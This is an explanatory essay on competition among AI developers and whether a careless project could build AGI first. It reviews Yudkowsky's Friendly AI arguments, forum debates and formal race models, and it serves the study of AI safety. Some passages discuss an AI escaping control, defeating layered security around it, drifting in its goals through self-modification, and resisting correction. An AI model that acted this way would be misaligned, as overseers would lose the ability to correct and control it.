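# Competition and cooperation between AI projects, and whether a careless project could build general intelligence first

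## What the question asks

The race to artificial general intelligence is the competition among companies, and to a lesser extent governments, to build an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Each project, whether a company, a state programme or a research group, has to decide how much time, money and computing power to spend on safety, and some of that spending may slow it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already raises the worry that a project that has not learned to make its AI safe might finish ahead of those that have. In this debate, a project is careful if it holds back until it has finished its safety work and careless if it doesn't, even if it skips precautions because it sincerely thinks the danger is small.

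### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from older AI mainly in breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could only play chess, while an AGI could learn chess, draft a contract and repair software. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, sets a higher bar, requiring an AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that. The choice of definition matters in a race to build AGI because it determines when a project has won. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were already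 speaking of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even once it can make real-world plans and even if it goes on to far exceed human ability. In one failure Yudkowsky discusses, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware for the calculation and kills humanity in the process, without any malice. Most researchers now use the term alignment for the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intended. Rendall and colleagues explain that this is hard with present methods because developers train a system by rewarding what it does and mostly cannot see why it does it. A project therefore needs both the ability to make an AI intelligent and the ability to give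 it the right goals, which is called its Friendliness capability. A project can be strong in the first and weak in the second.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested it in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) explains that its speed is hard to predict because each improvement helps an AI find the next one, but the easiest improvements run out first. An early and modest example is the "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses assumed numbers to work through a fast scenario, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research at the end goes ten times as fast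 as at the start on the same computing power, and computing power doubles every six months. The first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses the term "first-mover effect" for the case in which the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence. His example is that humans and chimpanzees are close cousins, but humans got to language and technology a little earlier and ended up with all of it. If AI follows that pattern, someone has to get safety right only once, but on the first try and before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. If progress is more gradual, others may still be able to contain the damage even if a careless project builds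 general intelligence first. There are reasons to expect gradual progress. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production, and others expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly.

### Why racing projects skimp on safety

Suppose three evenly matched companies are close to AGI and one of them skips a month of testing. That company alone gains a better chance of arriving first, but the extra danger falls on all three companies and on everyone else. Gan distinguishes the contest for commercial leadership from what he calls the hazard externality, which is that a company bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. Every company in Gan's model cares about catastrophe, since a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them own, but each considers only a fraction of the harm while counting the full benefit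 of arriving first.

Expectations about rivals make this worse. A disaster would end every firm's profits, but each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Governments reason the same way. In September 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

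The more a project minds losing, the more strongly this reasoning affects it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, call this enmity and measure it from zero to one. At zero, a project does not care who builds a safe AI. At one, it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by taking risks. Honest disagreement about the danger can have the same effect without enmity. If ten projects each estimate the danger and each goes ahead when its own estimate looks acceptable, the most optimistic project decides for all ten. This is usually called the unilateralist's curse, which Rendall and colleagues discuss.

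Competition, however, discourages some kinds of safety work but not others. A chatbot that misleads customers is a bad product, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in safety. On that account, firms neglect research into catastrophes that are unlikely or still some way off. Fudenberg and Koh also find conditions under which two profit-seeking rivals restrain themselves instead of racing, without any government involvement, because both want to avoid the disaster. Competition does create pressure to skimp on safety, but the strength of that pressure varies, and much of the later argument concerns what it depends on.

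### Three meanings of "win"

People who talk about winning the race to AGI may mean any of three things. A project can build AGI before anyone else. It can keep control of what it has built, so that its staff can direct, correct and stop it. Or it can end up with the world its members wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues' model separates finishing an AI first from being able to control it. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Chance then determines whether the system is profitable or disastrous, with odds that depend on the precautions the team kept. They say in a footnote that a team with a disastrous AI has still "won" the race.

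Controlling a superintelligence also does not guarantee a good outcome. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that a government might use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to set up a dictatorship at home, or that a frightened rival might attack before the system was ready. A project may also get what it wanted without finishing first. OpenAI writes in its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build an AGI that benefits everyone.

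| The project and what happens to it | Finishes first? | Keeps control? | Gets the outcome it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful project arrives first, and its safety work holds | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Careful project arrives first, and its safety work fails anyway | Yes | No | No |
| Careless project arrives first and is lucky | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Careless project arrives first and loses control | Yes | No | No |
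| Careful project comes second to a rival that keeps control | No | Not of the first AGI | Depends on its enmity |
| Careful project comes second to a careless rival that loses control | No | Not of the first AGI | No |

If a careless project builds general intelligence first and loses control of it, neither that project nor its rivals will control it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country with a decisive lead in superintelligence might place itself above all the others, but that if the AI escapes, it may take that place instead. Care changes the odds but doesn't guarantee the outcome, so the table includes a careful project that fails and a careless one that succeeds. The last row is a problem for careful projects because, if the first-mover effect holds, their own precautions do not protect them from another project's accident.

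### Speed and agreement

The topic includes two questions that need different evidence: whether a careless project would be faster, and when rivals would accept common safety standards.

The answer to the question about speed depends on two quantities. The first is what researchers call the alignment tax, the time, computing power, money or performance that a project gives up to do safety work. Some safety work also improves the product, so its tax may be small or even negative. The second is the lead, the distance between one project and the next in time or capability. A project that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety work and still finish first, but a project that is one month ahead cannot. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for an all-out American effort rested on the argument that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work. Rendall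 and colleagues doubt that the lead would be used that way, because they see little concern for alignment in the present American administration.

If all projects agree to a standard that delays them equally, their order stays the same. A careful project could then take precautions without losing its place, even if a careless one would be much faster, provided its rivals took the same precautions. The obstacles are trust and proof. A project can commit unilaterally, which binds it whatever its rivals do, or conditionally, which binds it only if they do the same. A conditional commitment is of little use without verification, some means for each side to check that the others are keeping to it. Projects could, for example, agree on pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast AI capabilities advance. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026.

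The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Even if safety required little sacrifice, rivals might reject a common standard because they think the danger is exaggerated, or because they suspect, like some critics Fudenberg and Koh cite, that intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Rivals might also accept a standard that required large sacrifices because they shared a fear of the danger.

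### The competitors in December 2026

Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia behind them. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four rulers, four fates"), a Chinese profile from August 2026, counts xAI, now merged with the rocket company SpaceX, as a fourth American giant. China has more competitors. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax also maintain their own model families. Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (June 2026) describes these developers pressing on to very large models despite American restrictions. Companies from outside the AI industry keep joining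 them, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens this to Apple and the delivery firm DoorDash starting their own language models from scratch. Commentators disagree about whether the best Chinese models trail the American ones by weeks or by months.

It is less certain that all of these companies are running the same race. Gul says American firms are making moonshot attempts at AGI, while China is more interested in practical applications and in spreading AI through its economy. Rendall and colleagues go further, arguing that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. Their view is hard to reconcile with Bessent's confidence about what China would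 do during a pause. The disagreement matters for common standards because a rival that is not racing should be easier to bring into an agreement.

### The kinds of evidence

Arguments from first principles can identify which facts the answer depends on, such as how much of the work of building an AI goes into its goals, but they cannot supply those facts. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions. The results are sometimes counterintuitive, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues find that danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. These findings are compatible because teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, whereas firms in the 2026 model observe and respond to each other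 over time. The numbers in such models also need caution. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent, a judgment borrowed from a forecasting group's worked example, and says plainly that it is not an estimate.

Past technology races show how governments and companies behaved when the stakes were real. The usual comparison is the nuclear arms race, which is a better guide to the fear of a rival than to the loss of control, because nuclear weapons don't pursue goals of their own. Simulated races allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes one such simulation, and its title states the main result. The weakness of these experiments is that their participants are not risking a company or a country.

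The most direct evidence on the question about speed comes from measurements of how much safety work slows a project and how far ahead the leading projects are. These measurements describe present systems, though, and aligning a much more capable AI could slow a project by quite a different amount. Leads are also hard for outsiders to judge, because companies use models internally before releasing them.

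The record shows how companies and governments act when safety requires a sacrifice, which can differ from what they say. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported such warnings alongside a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, about OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

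## Arguments about whether a careless project would be faster

In 2001 nobody had a working design for AGI, so the first people to ask whether a careless project would finish before a careful one had to rely on reasoning. Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that carelessness would save very little time. Critics, including a future co-founder of DeepMind, thought it would save a lot. The dispute continued in essays and forum threads for the next dozen years, gradually shifting from how long safety work takes to whether a project gains anything by finishing first with an AI it cannot trust.

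### The forecast of 2001

Yudkowsky pictures the intelligence a researcher needs to build an AI as a line that starts far above human ability and falls as computers improve. People usually picture a rising curve of computing power instead, with AI arriving when the curve crosses the level of the human brain. Below Yudkowsky's line is a row of peaks, one for each project, and the height of each peak is the ability of the people working there. When the line reaches the tallest peak, that project builds the first AI.

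Five quantities then matter. The intelligence needed to create an AI falls as computers improve. The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness does not, because Yudkowsky considers Friendliness a problem of design and understanding that faster computers do not make easier. He separately lists the intelligence needed to apply such a theory and the intelligence needed to accept that one is necessary, since a team could fail at either even after the theory is published. The fifth quantity is how much talent, compared with money and luck, determines which project gets ahead.

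Yudkowsky argued that while computers are weak, building an AI takes more genius than making it Friendly, so a team that can build one can probably also make it Friendly. He thought this was still true in 2001. As computers became more powerful, he expected Friendliness to become the harder part, so that people who could never have worked out a theory of it would be able to build an AI. He concluded that Friendly AI should come soon after AI became possible, and that postponing the safety research would not make it easier.

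He based his forecast about speed on an estimate of labour. He expected that even an all-out project would need at most a tenth as many programmer-hours for Friendliness as for the rest of the AI. If the rest took a hundred programmer-years, Friendliness would take ten at most, and a five-year project would take the same staff five and a half years. A project that skipped the work "should not have a huge advantage", and differences in funding or talent would probably outweigh any advantage it did have. He also expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle Friendliness well, so speed and care would tend to go together.

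Whether those six months matter depends on the size of the lead. Yudkowsky discusses a "controlled ascent", in which programmers hold back an AI's self-improvement so that they can check it as it grows, and he advises keeping the ascent short compared with the gaps between projects. So even on his account, a close race limits how careful a project can be.

The estimate also leaves out the research needed to invent the theory. It covers writing a Friendly architecture and teaching the AI its goals, on the assumption that somebody already knows how. Yudkowsky lists inventing the theory as a separate item and doesn't estimate how long it would take. If it takes fifteen years, a project that waits for it is delayed by fifteen years, however few programmers it needs afterwards. This omission seemed smaller in 2001 than it does now, because Yudkowsky believed his paper described the design features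 a Friendly AI would need.

### When computing power is plentiful

Yudkowsky made one large exception, for "supersaturated" computing power. He used the term for a single computer with a thousand times the power of a human brain, or a worldwide network with a million times. At that level, someone might create an AI by accident, and directed evolution (generating many variants of a program, keeping the best and repeating) would work as well as deliberate design or better.

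That removes the basis of the ten-to-one estimate. Such a search produces capable programs quickly and with little human effort, but it makes Friendliness somewhat harder. Teaching the AI its goals becomes the programmers' biggest job, and a project that skips it will finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive this if ten leading projects were competing, "but not a hundred".

He gives no calculation, but the number of projects matters a great deal if each decides independently. If each has a 95 percent chance of doing the safety work, the chance that all of them do it is about 60 percent with ten projects and about 0.6 percent with a hundred. Projects that follow a shared norm do not decide independently, so the chance that all of them do the work could be much higher, or much lower if the norm is to cut corners.

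Modern large-scale training resembles the exception in its method. Developers choose a large language model's architecture and a measure of success, but they do not write out how the model reasons. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings, step by step, to improve its score. Evolution tries variants at random, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes are better, but developers still end up with a working system whose goals nobody designed.

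In the supersaturated world almost anyone can build an AI, whereas the leading models of 2026 still take large teams and enormous computing budgets. It is hard to say whether current computers have passed Yudkowsky's thresholds, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands.

*Creating Friendly AI* also describes an intermediate case that fits the present better. In that case, computing power has made AI easier to build than Friendliness, accidents are still unlikely, and money matters more than talent in determining which project leads. Yudkowsky wrote that safety then depends on how widely AI researchers know and accept a workable theory of Friendliness. The AI companies have no such theory, and the warning from OpenAI's chief scientist about scaling at full speed reflects that. The ten-to-one estimate therefore provides little reassurance now, and researchers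 would need to measure, rather than deduce, how much time safety work takes from today's projects.

### Finishing first with the wrong AI

By 2008 Yudkowsky no longer thought that being ahead of careless rivals was enough. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have been fatal. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, but the quality of his arguments would not have changed the result. He wrote that a project is not "being graded on a curve", meaning that even the best of the available projects can build an AI that kills everyone.

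A project can be safer than its rivals without being safe enough. If one project has a 5 percent chance of building a safe AI and every other has 1 percent, the first is five times as likely to succeed as any rival but still has a 95 percent chance of failing. Yudkowsky mostly compared projects with each other in 2001, but in 2008 he asked whether any of them was good enough. For his own part, he stopped and said that he was not ready to write code. He adds that this is hard to say in a field that gives credit to people who have code, or at least a company about to write some.

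One argument against stopping to work on safety is that projects that do not care about it would then build general intelligence first. Yudkowsky once used this argument himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he suggests that researchers find it persuasive because they can vividly imagine a rival winning but cannot really imagine killing six billion people by mistake. That may well be true of some of them, but explaining why they believe the argument does not settle whether careless projects would in fact be first.

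Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made this point in a comment on the essay. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendliness before building a powerful AGI, and he thought it was risky for two reasons. He thought people working on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably overlook something important. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who did things in that order was unlikely to be first.

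Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know the destination is good. If builders plan to launch an AGI only once they know it is Friendly, they cannot speed up that plan by leaving out Friendliness. They can only switch to a different plan that ends in destruction sooner. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has made a similar point about the companies now racing, calling their speed "not clearly good, even selfishly". It compares them to champions playing furious chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

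Yudkowsky answered Legg on technical grounds, denying that Friendliness was an extra component that a careful project adds and a careless one omits. He wrote that "do the right thing" was the AI itself, and that research on Friendliness was research on AGI with the unstable designs crossed out. Legg replied that this did not change his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and that its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity if it was not going to be first.

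Legg was predicting who would finish first, while Nesov was explaining what finishing first would be worth, so both can be right. One reader remarked that in that case "we're all doomed". A later commenter suggested that if one group completes the theory of Friendliness at about the time another completes an AGI, the two might combine their work, whereas if everyone works on AGI there will be nothing to combine. This would require a safety theory that fits other people's designs, and Yudkowsky had just argued that Friendliness is not a module. Carl Shulman, who later wrote *Racing to the Precipice* with Armstrong and Bostrom, said that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival can be the right decision, but that people go wrong by applying the argument with a bias in their own favour.

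Legg's prediction has held up well. The companies that lead in 2026 built powerful systems without waiting for a theory of Friendliness.

### The case for imperfect designs

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala developed the same objection at greater length. "SI" was the Singularity Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, which soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Fox and Sotala understood its plan as being to develop a perfect theory of safe AI and then build an AGI on that theory before anyone else built one.

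Fox and Sotala wrote that the institute was ahead on theory because hardly anyone else was working on it, but they saw no reason to expect it to be ahead on building. The AGI designs of the time, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems that combined many techniques in ways their builders could not fully anticipate. A team willing to use anything that works has more options at every step than a team restricted to what it can prove safe. Fox and Sotala argued that one of the teams without that restriction would therefore build general intelligence first.

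People at the institute had told Fox and Sotala that a careless project would be slower. In the institute's view, nobody can add safety to a finished AI, so research on Friendliness forces a team to settle basic questions of architecture that every AGI builder must eventually settle. They expected careless teams to waste years on misguided designs and succeed only when hardware became powerful enough for something close to brute force. Fox and Sotala doubted that an elegant theory would save so much time. They pointed to AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent, which its developers had so far turned only into toy systems. The institute's safety proofs might also be wrong.

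The leading systems of 2026 were built by training huge networks on huge amounts of data. They don't rely on a formal theory of Friendliness or descend from OpenCog, so neither side predicted the outcome exactly. Their training is fairly close to the brute-force approach that the institute expected careless teams to succeed with, so the institute was partly right about its rivals' methods. Fox and Sotala were right that those rivals would succeed first.

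Fox and Sotala wanted some effort to go into imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs. In their example, a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety gives an overall chance of 0.10, while a 40 percent chance of achieving a measure that is 40 percent safe gives 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. With those chances of success, the less ambitious strategy is better as long as the measure is more than 25 percent safe.

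They granted that if the first AGI were certain to improve itself into a superintelligence almost immediately, imperfect measures would fail and only the perfect theory would be worth trying, however poor its chances. But they did not think anybody could be certain of that. They suggested that people are so overconfident that an intuitive estimate of "99%" really means about 70%.

### Small risks that accumulate

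Yudkowsky replied under the post that the 40 percent was an illusion. He said he had met many people who thought their safety ideas had a 40 percent chance of working, when he knew the ideas had none. His main reason was that a self-improving AI changes its own code repeatedly. If each change carries its own small chance of warping the AI's goals, the goals are practically certain to warp over "a billion modifications". A project that settled for a 40 percent solution would never examine the problem closely enough to find this out.

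If each modification has a probability *p* of corrupting the goals, independently of the others, the chance that the goals survive *n* modifications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. For illustration, if the risk is one in a million and there are ten million modifications, *pn* is 10 and the goals have about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving. With Yudkowsky's figure of a billion modifications, the risk per modification would have to be below about one in 1.4 billion for the goals to have an even chance of surviving.

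If we apply the 0.005 percent safety figure to Fox and Sotala's comparison, a 40 percent chance of achieving the measure is worth about 0.00002. The 10 percent long shot is worth about five thousand times as much.

This argument assumes that the failures are independent, and they may not be. Suppose that the AI checks each change to itself by a method that is either sound or unsound. If the method is sound, all ten million modifications go through safely, and if it is unsound, one of the first few ruins the AI. The chance of success is then the chance that the method is sound, regardless of the number of modifications. Yudkowsky would not have disagreed, since he hoped to find a sound method. Self-modification begins inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, so he thought exact methods might remove the separate risk from each step. He objected to people who did not realise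 that they needed such a method.

The risk per modification could also shrink as the AI gets better at checking its work. If the first modification carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the AI's goals have about a 98 percent chance of surviving, however many modifications follow. In the discussion under Fox and Sotala's post, one participant noted that an intelligent AI has its own reason to guard its goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it came to have different ones. This is reassuring if the goals were right to begin with, but the same tendency would lead an AI with wrong goals to resist correction.

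The number of steps may not be in the millions. Companies in 2026 improve their systems largely by training a new model and testing it before release. If each of ten generations carried a 1 percent risk of failure, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 90 percent. But a new model is a far bigger change than an edit to one line of code, and nobody has shown that the risk per generation is as low as 1 percent.

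Elsewhere in the discussion, assuming that failures are independent helped the optimists. A participant proposed several layers of security around an AI, so that one error would not defeat them all. If three layers each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. Someone else objected that an AI more intelligent than its keepers would look for a single weakness running through every layer, in which case three layers protect no better than one. The pessimists were thus assuming that failures are independent when they accumulate over time, but linked when several would have to happen at once. These assumptions are less inconsistent than they sound, because bugs turn up more or less at random, while an adversary looks for the weak point. Yudkowsky accepted alarms and monitoring as fallbacks that could warn a project to abandon an unsafe approach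 in time, but he thought it suicidal to respond to an alarm by patching the fault and carrying on.

One reply to Yudkowsky was that the real disagreement concerned how quickly the first AGI would take off. If the takeoff began slowly, some people could keep early, imperfect AGIs in check while others finished a trustworthy design. A contributor to a forum discussion later in 2013, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, estimated how useful such a slow period might be. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build an AGI in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs not far above human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should manage it in less than a month, since 50 years of work would take about 15 days at that speed.

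This is the best argument for building an AI first and making it safe afterwards. It requires a project to hold its AIs back for those weeks, check what they produce, and be far enough ahead that no rival overtakes it. Sceptics also doubted that an AI could do the work if its builders could not say exactly what problem they wanted it to solve.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded the narrower point about speed. He asked why anyone should expect the institute's AGI design to be ahead of others and answered, "We shouldn't. It probably won't." He still wanted to try, and he also wanted to get to know the people likely to lead AGI projects ten to forty years later, so that they would think about Friendliness with the institute. He suspected that 2013 was too early to win many of them over, because the institute did not yet have clear enough arguments or enough research progress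 to show them.

### Setting speed against safety

In a related forum debate about the institute, one commenter compared strategies by multiplying the probability of winning the race by the probability of a good outcome given a win, or P(*W*) × P(*G*|*W*). Winning meant building an AI powerful enough to protect humanity from all later ones. The commenter thought that a project that insisted on formal proofs of Friendliness was many orders of magnitude less likely to win than one that took another promising route. He put the chance of a good outcome by the other route at more than 1 percent, and on those estimates the other route is clearly better.

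A defender of formal proofs has to argue that the less formal project's AI has a minute chance of turning out well to overturn that result. Suppose the less formal project wins half the time. If its AI then turns out well 1 percent of the time, its overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 percent, and even a perfectly safe formal project would need more than a 0.5 percent chance of winning to do better. If its AI turns out well one time in a million, the formal project needs only a chance of more than one in two million. The two sides disagreed so much about how likely the less formal project's AI was to turn out well that no plausible estimate of speed could have settled the dispute.

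The formula counts every lost race as worthless, but a rival's AI might turn out well too. If *r* is the chance of a good outcome when a rival wins, and *g* is the chance when one's own project wins, the overall chance of a good outcome is *r* + P(*W*) × (*g* − *r*).

Whether a project should cut precautions can depend on how likely a rival's AI is to turn out well. In an invented example, a careful project has a 10 percent chance of winning and is safe 90 percent of the time if it does. Cutting precautions would raise its chance of winning to 50 percent, but it would then be safe only 20 percent of the time if it won. Its chance of winning safely is 9 percent with precautions and 10 percent without, which slightly favours cutting them. But if a rival's AI would turn out well 15 percent of the time, the overall chance of a good outcome is 22.5 percent with precautions and 17.5 percent without.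 The hasty project wins far more often, but its AI is only slightly more likely than a rival's to turn out well.

Nesov's reply to Legg follows from the same formula. If a project is only as safe as its rivals, *g* equals *r*, and becoming faster doesn't change the outlook. Speed improves the outlook only if the project is safer than whoever would otherwise win, but every project can believe this of itself. The formula also assumes that joining the race leaves *r* unchanged. Rivals may instead respond to a new competitor by taking fewer precautions, as formal models of races allow.

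### Friendly projects and friendly products

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how AI might take off, the economist Robin Hanson asked which of two problems "friendly AI" was meant to solve. The first, which he called project friendliness, is whether the winning project will treat the losers well. The second, product friendliness, is whether the AI will cooperate with its makers or rebel against them.

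For worries about the project, Hanson offered familiar remedies, in which rivals merge, share information or buy shares in each other. He took his example from the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who lend money to nations at war. A banker whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. A project that owned part of its rival would lose less by coming second, and so would have less reason to rush. Hanson expected that where such arrangements failed, the cause would be the distrust that hinders all human cooperation.

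Buying shares in a rival does not make its AI any easier to control. Hanson thought that projects had fairly strong reasons to avoid a rebellion by their AIs, so the most likely cause of one was a project misjudging how much control it had. When Yudkowsky said that this was his main concern, Hanson added that the problem was the project leaders with the most extreme biases. He thought that if all the leaders agreed the danger was serious, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to keep track of it.

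On this view, a careless project is one whose leader is unusually optimistic, as in the unilateralist's curse. Whether it finishes first depends on how much time its leader's optimism saves. Yudkowsky wanted to deal with such leaders by designing a safe AI and advertising it. Hanson thought institutions that pool information and produce a believable consensus, such as prediction markets, might do more to correct such leaders' extreme judgments.

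### A careful team that has to win

These arguments all assume that the careful project will stay careful, and address whether it can keep up. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) questions whether a project can remain careful while trying to win. Dai began arguing against the institute's plan in 2004. People now tend to excuse the plan on the grounds that nobody knew at the time how hard alignment would be, but Dai claims it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

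Part of the case is that the team would have had to rely on its own controversial theory of what morality is to tell an AI what is good. Dai had already raised this worry in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), which asks how a team could justifiably believe that it had complete and correct solutions to a range of philosophical problems. There might also be dangers that are hard to notice or to explain to others, which Dai calls illegible safety problems. A small team could not be confident of having found them all, so it would have been reckless to launch, and the plan served no purpose if the team was too cautious to do so.

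Another objection is that success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world, and most people, had they known, would not have trusted it with that. Dai also argues that the plan predictably drew others into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it harder for people calling for a pause to be heard. Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and DeepMind was founded after Yudkowsky introduced Legg to the investor Peter Thiel. If Dai is right, the careful project's attempt to win lowered the chance of a good outcome for everyone else.

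Steven Byrnes answered, partly as devil's advocate, that Dai was conflating warning the world about superintelligence with trying to build a Friendly AI. The warnings may well have attracted competitors, but the attempt to build a Friendly AI probably did not, since DeepMind's founders most likely expected the institute to fail. Byrnes agreed that the other objections were serious but thought them unavoidable. An international research centre would also have to rely on disputed philosophy, and it too would miss hidden problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. The plan had always been defended on the grounds that every alternative was worse, he argued, so listing its faults could not refute it. Dai proposed instead to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more genius scientists, who would then work on the problem. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses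 have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that more of them would probably just speed up both.

A second critic, Habryka, doubted that the institute had ever had such a plan. In about a decade of regular contact with its researchers, he had seen them trying to make progress on alignment, build up a research field and improve the judgment of people who would face important decisions. Dai replied that he meant an earlier period. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) supports him, since in it Yudkowsky summed up the mission as "just go do it". Habryka also gave the institute credit for stopping. Shulman had argued some 14 years earlier that a small, well-chosen team could abandon a line of research it could not show to be safe, and in Habryka's view this is roughly what happened. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its top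 focus. The episode counts against the fear that such a team would launch regardless, but it does not resolve Dai's dilemma for the plan, because a team that stops has not won the race.

A third participant thought a team should go ahead with the plan, but only if it really had solved the problem, had checked everything several times and had found a sane and moral way to handle the power it would gain. Dai doubted that any team working in secret and against the clock could meet those conditions. Dai pointed out that cryptographers have published proofs that systems are secure, and that the whole field has had the chance and the incentive to find mistakes in them, yet some of the systems have turned out years later to be insecure because the proof rested on a false assumption. The other participant answered that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure, given enough work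 and care. Dai's objection is that a race leaves a small team without the time or the outside critics for that work.

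## Mathematical models of a race without an agreement

Dai and his critics argued about whether a team can stay careful while trying to win. Armstrong and colleagues had modeled that question mathematically in 2013. In their model, each team takes the precautions that serve it best, given what its rivals are doing, and no team can make a binding promise.

### The model of 2013

In one model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

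A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0.5, a team values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. If capabilities run from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes who wins. If they run only from 0 to 0.5, a reckless team with the lowest capability can beat a careful team with the highest.

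Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team would do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

### A leader and one pursuer

The case of two teams that know each other's capability is simple enough to work out by hand. The gap between their capabilities is Δ, and the leader's safety level is *s*.

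If the trailing team accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, it has to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ. Its AI then works with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or, rearranged, *es* > Δ.

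The leader can keep its safety level as high as Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be totally safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive it from a more general model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They add that the trailing team's safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's.

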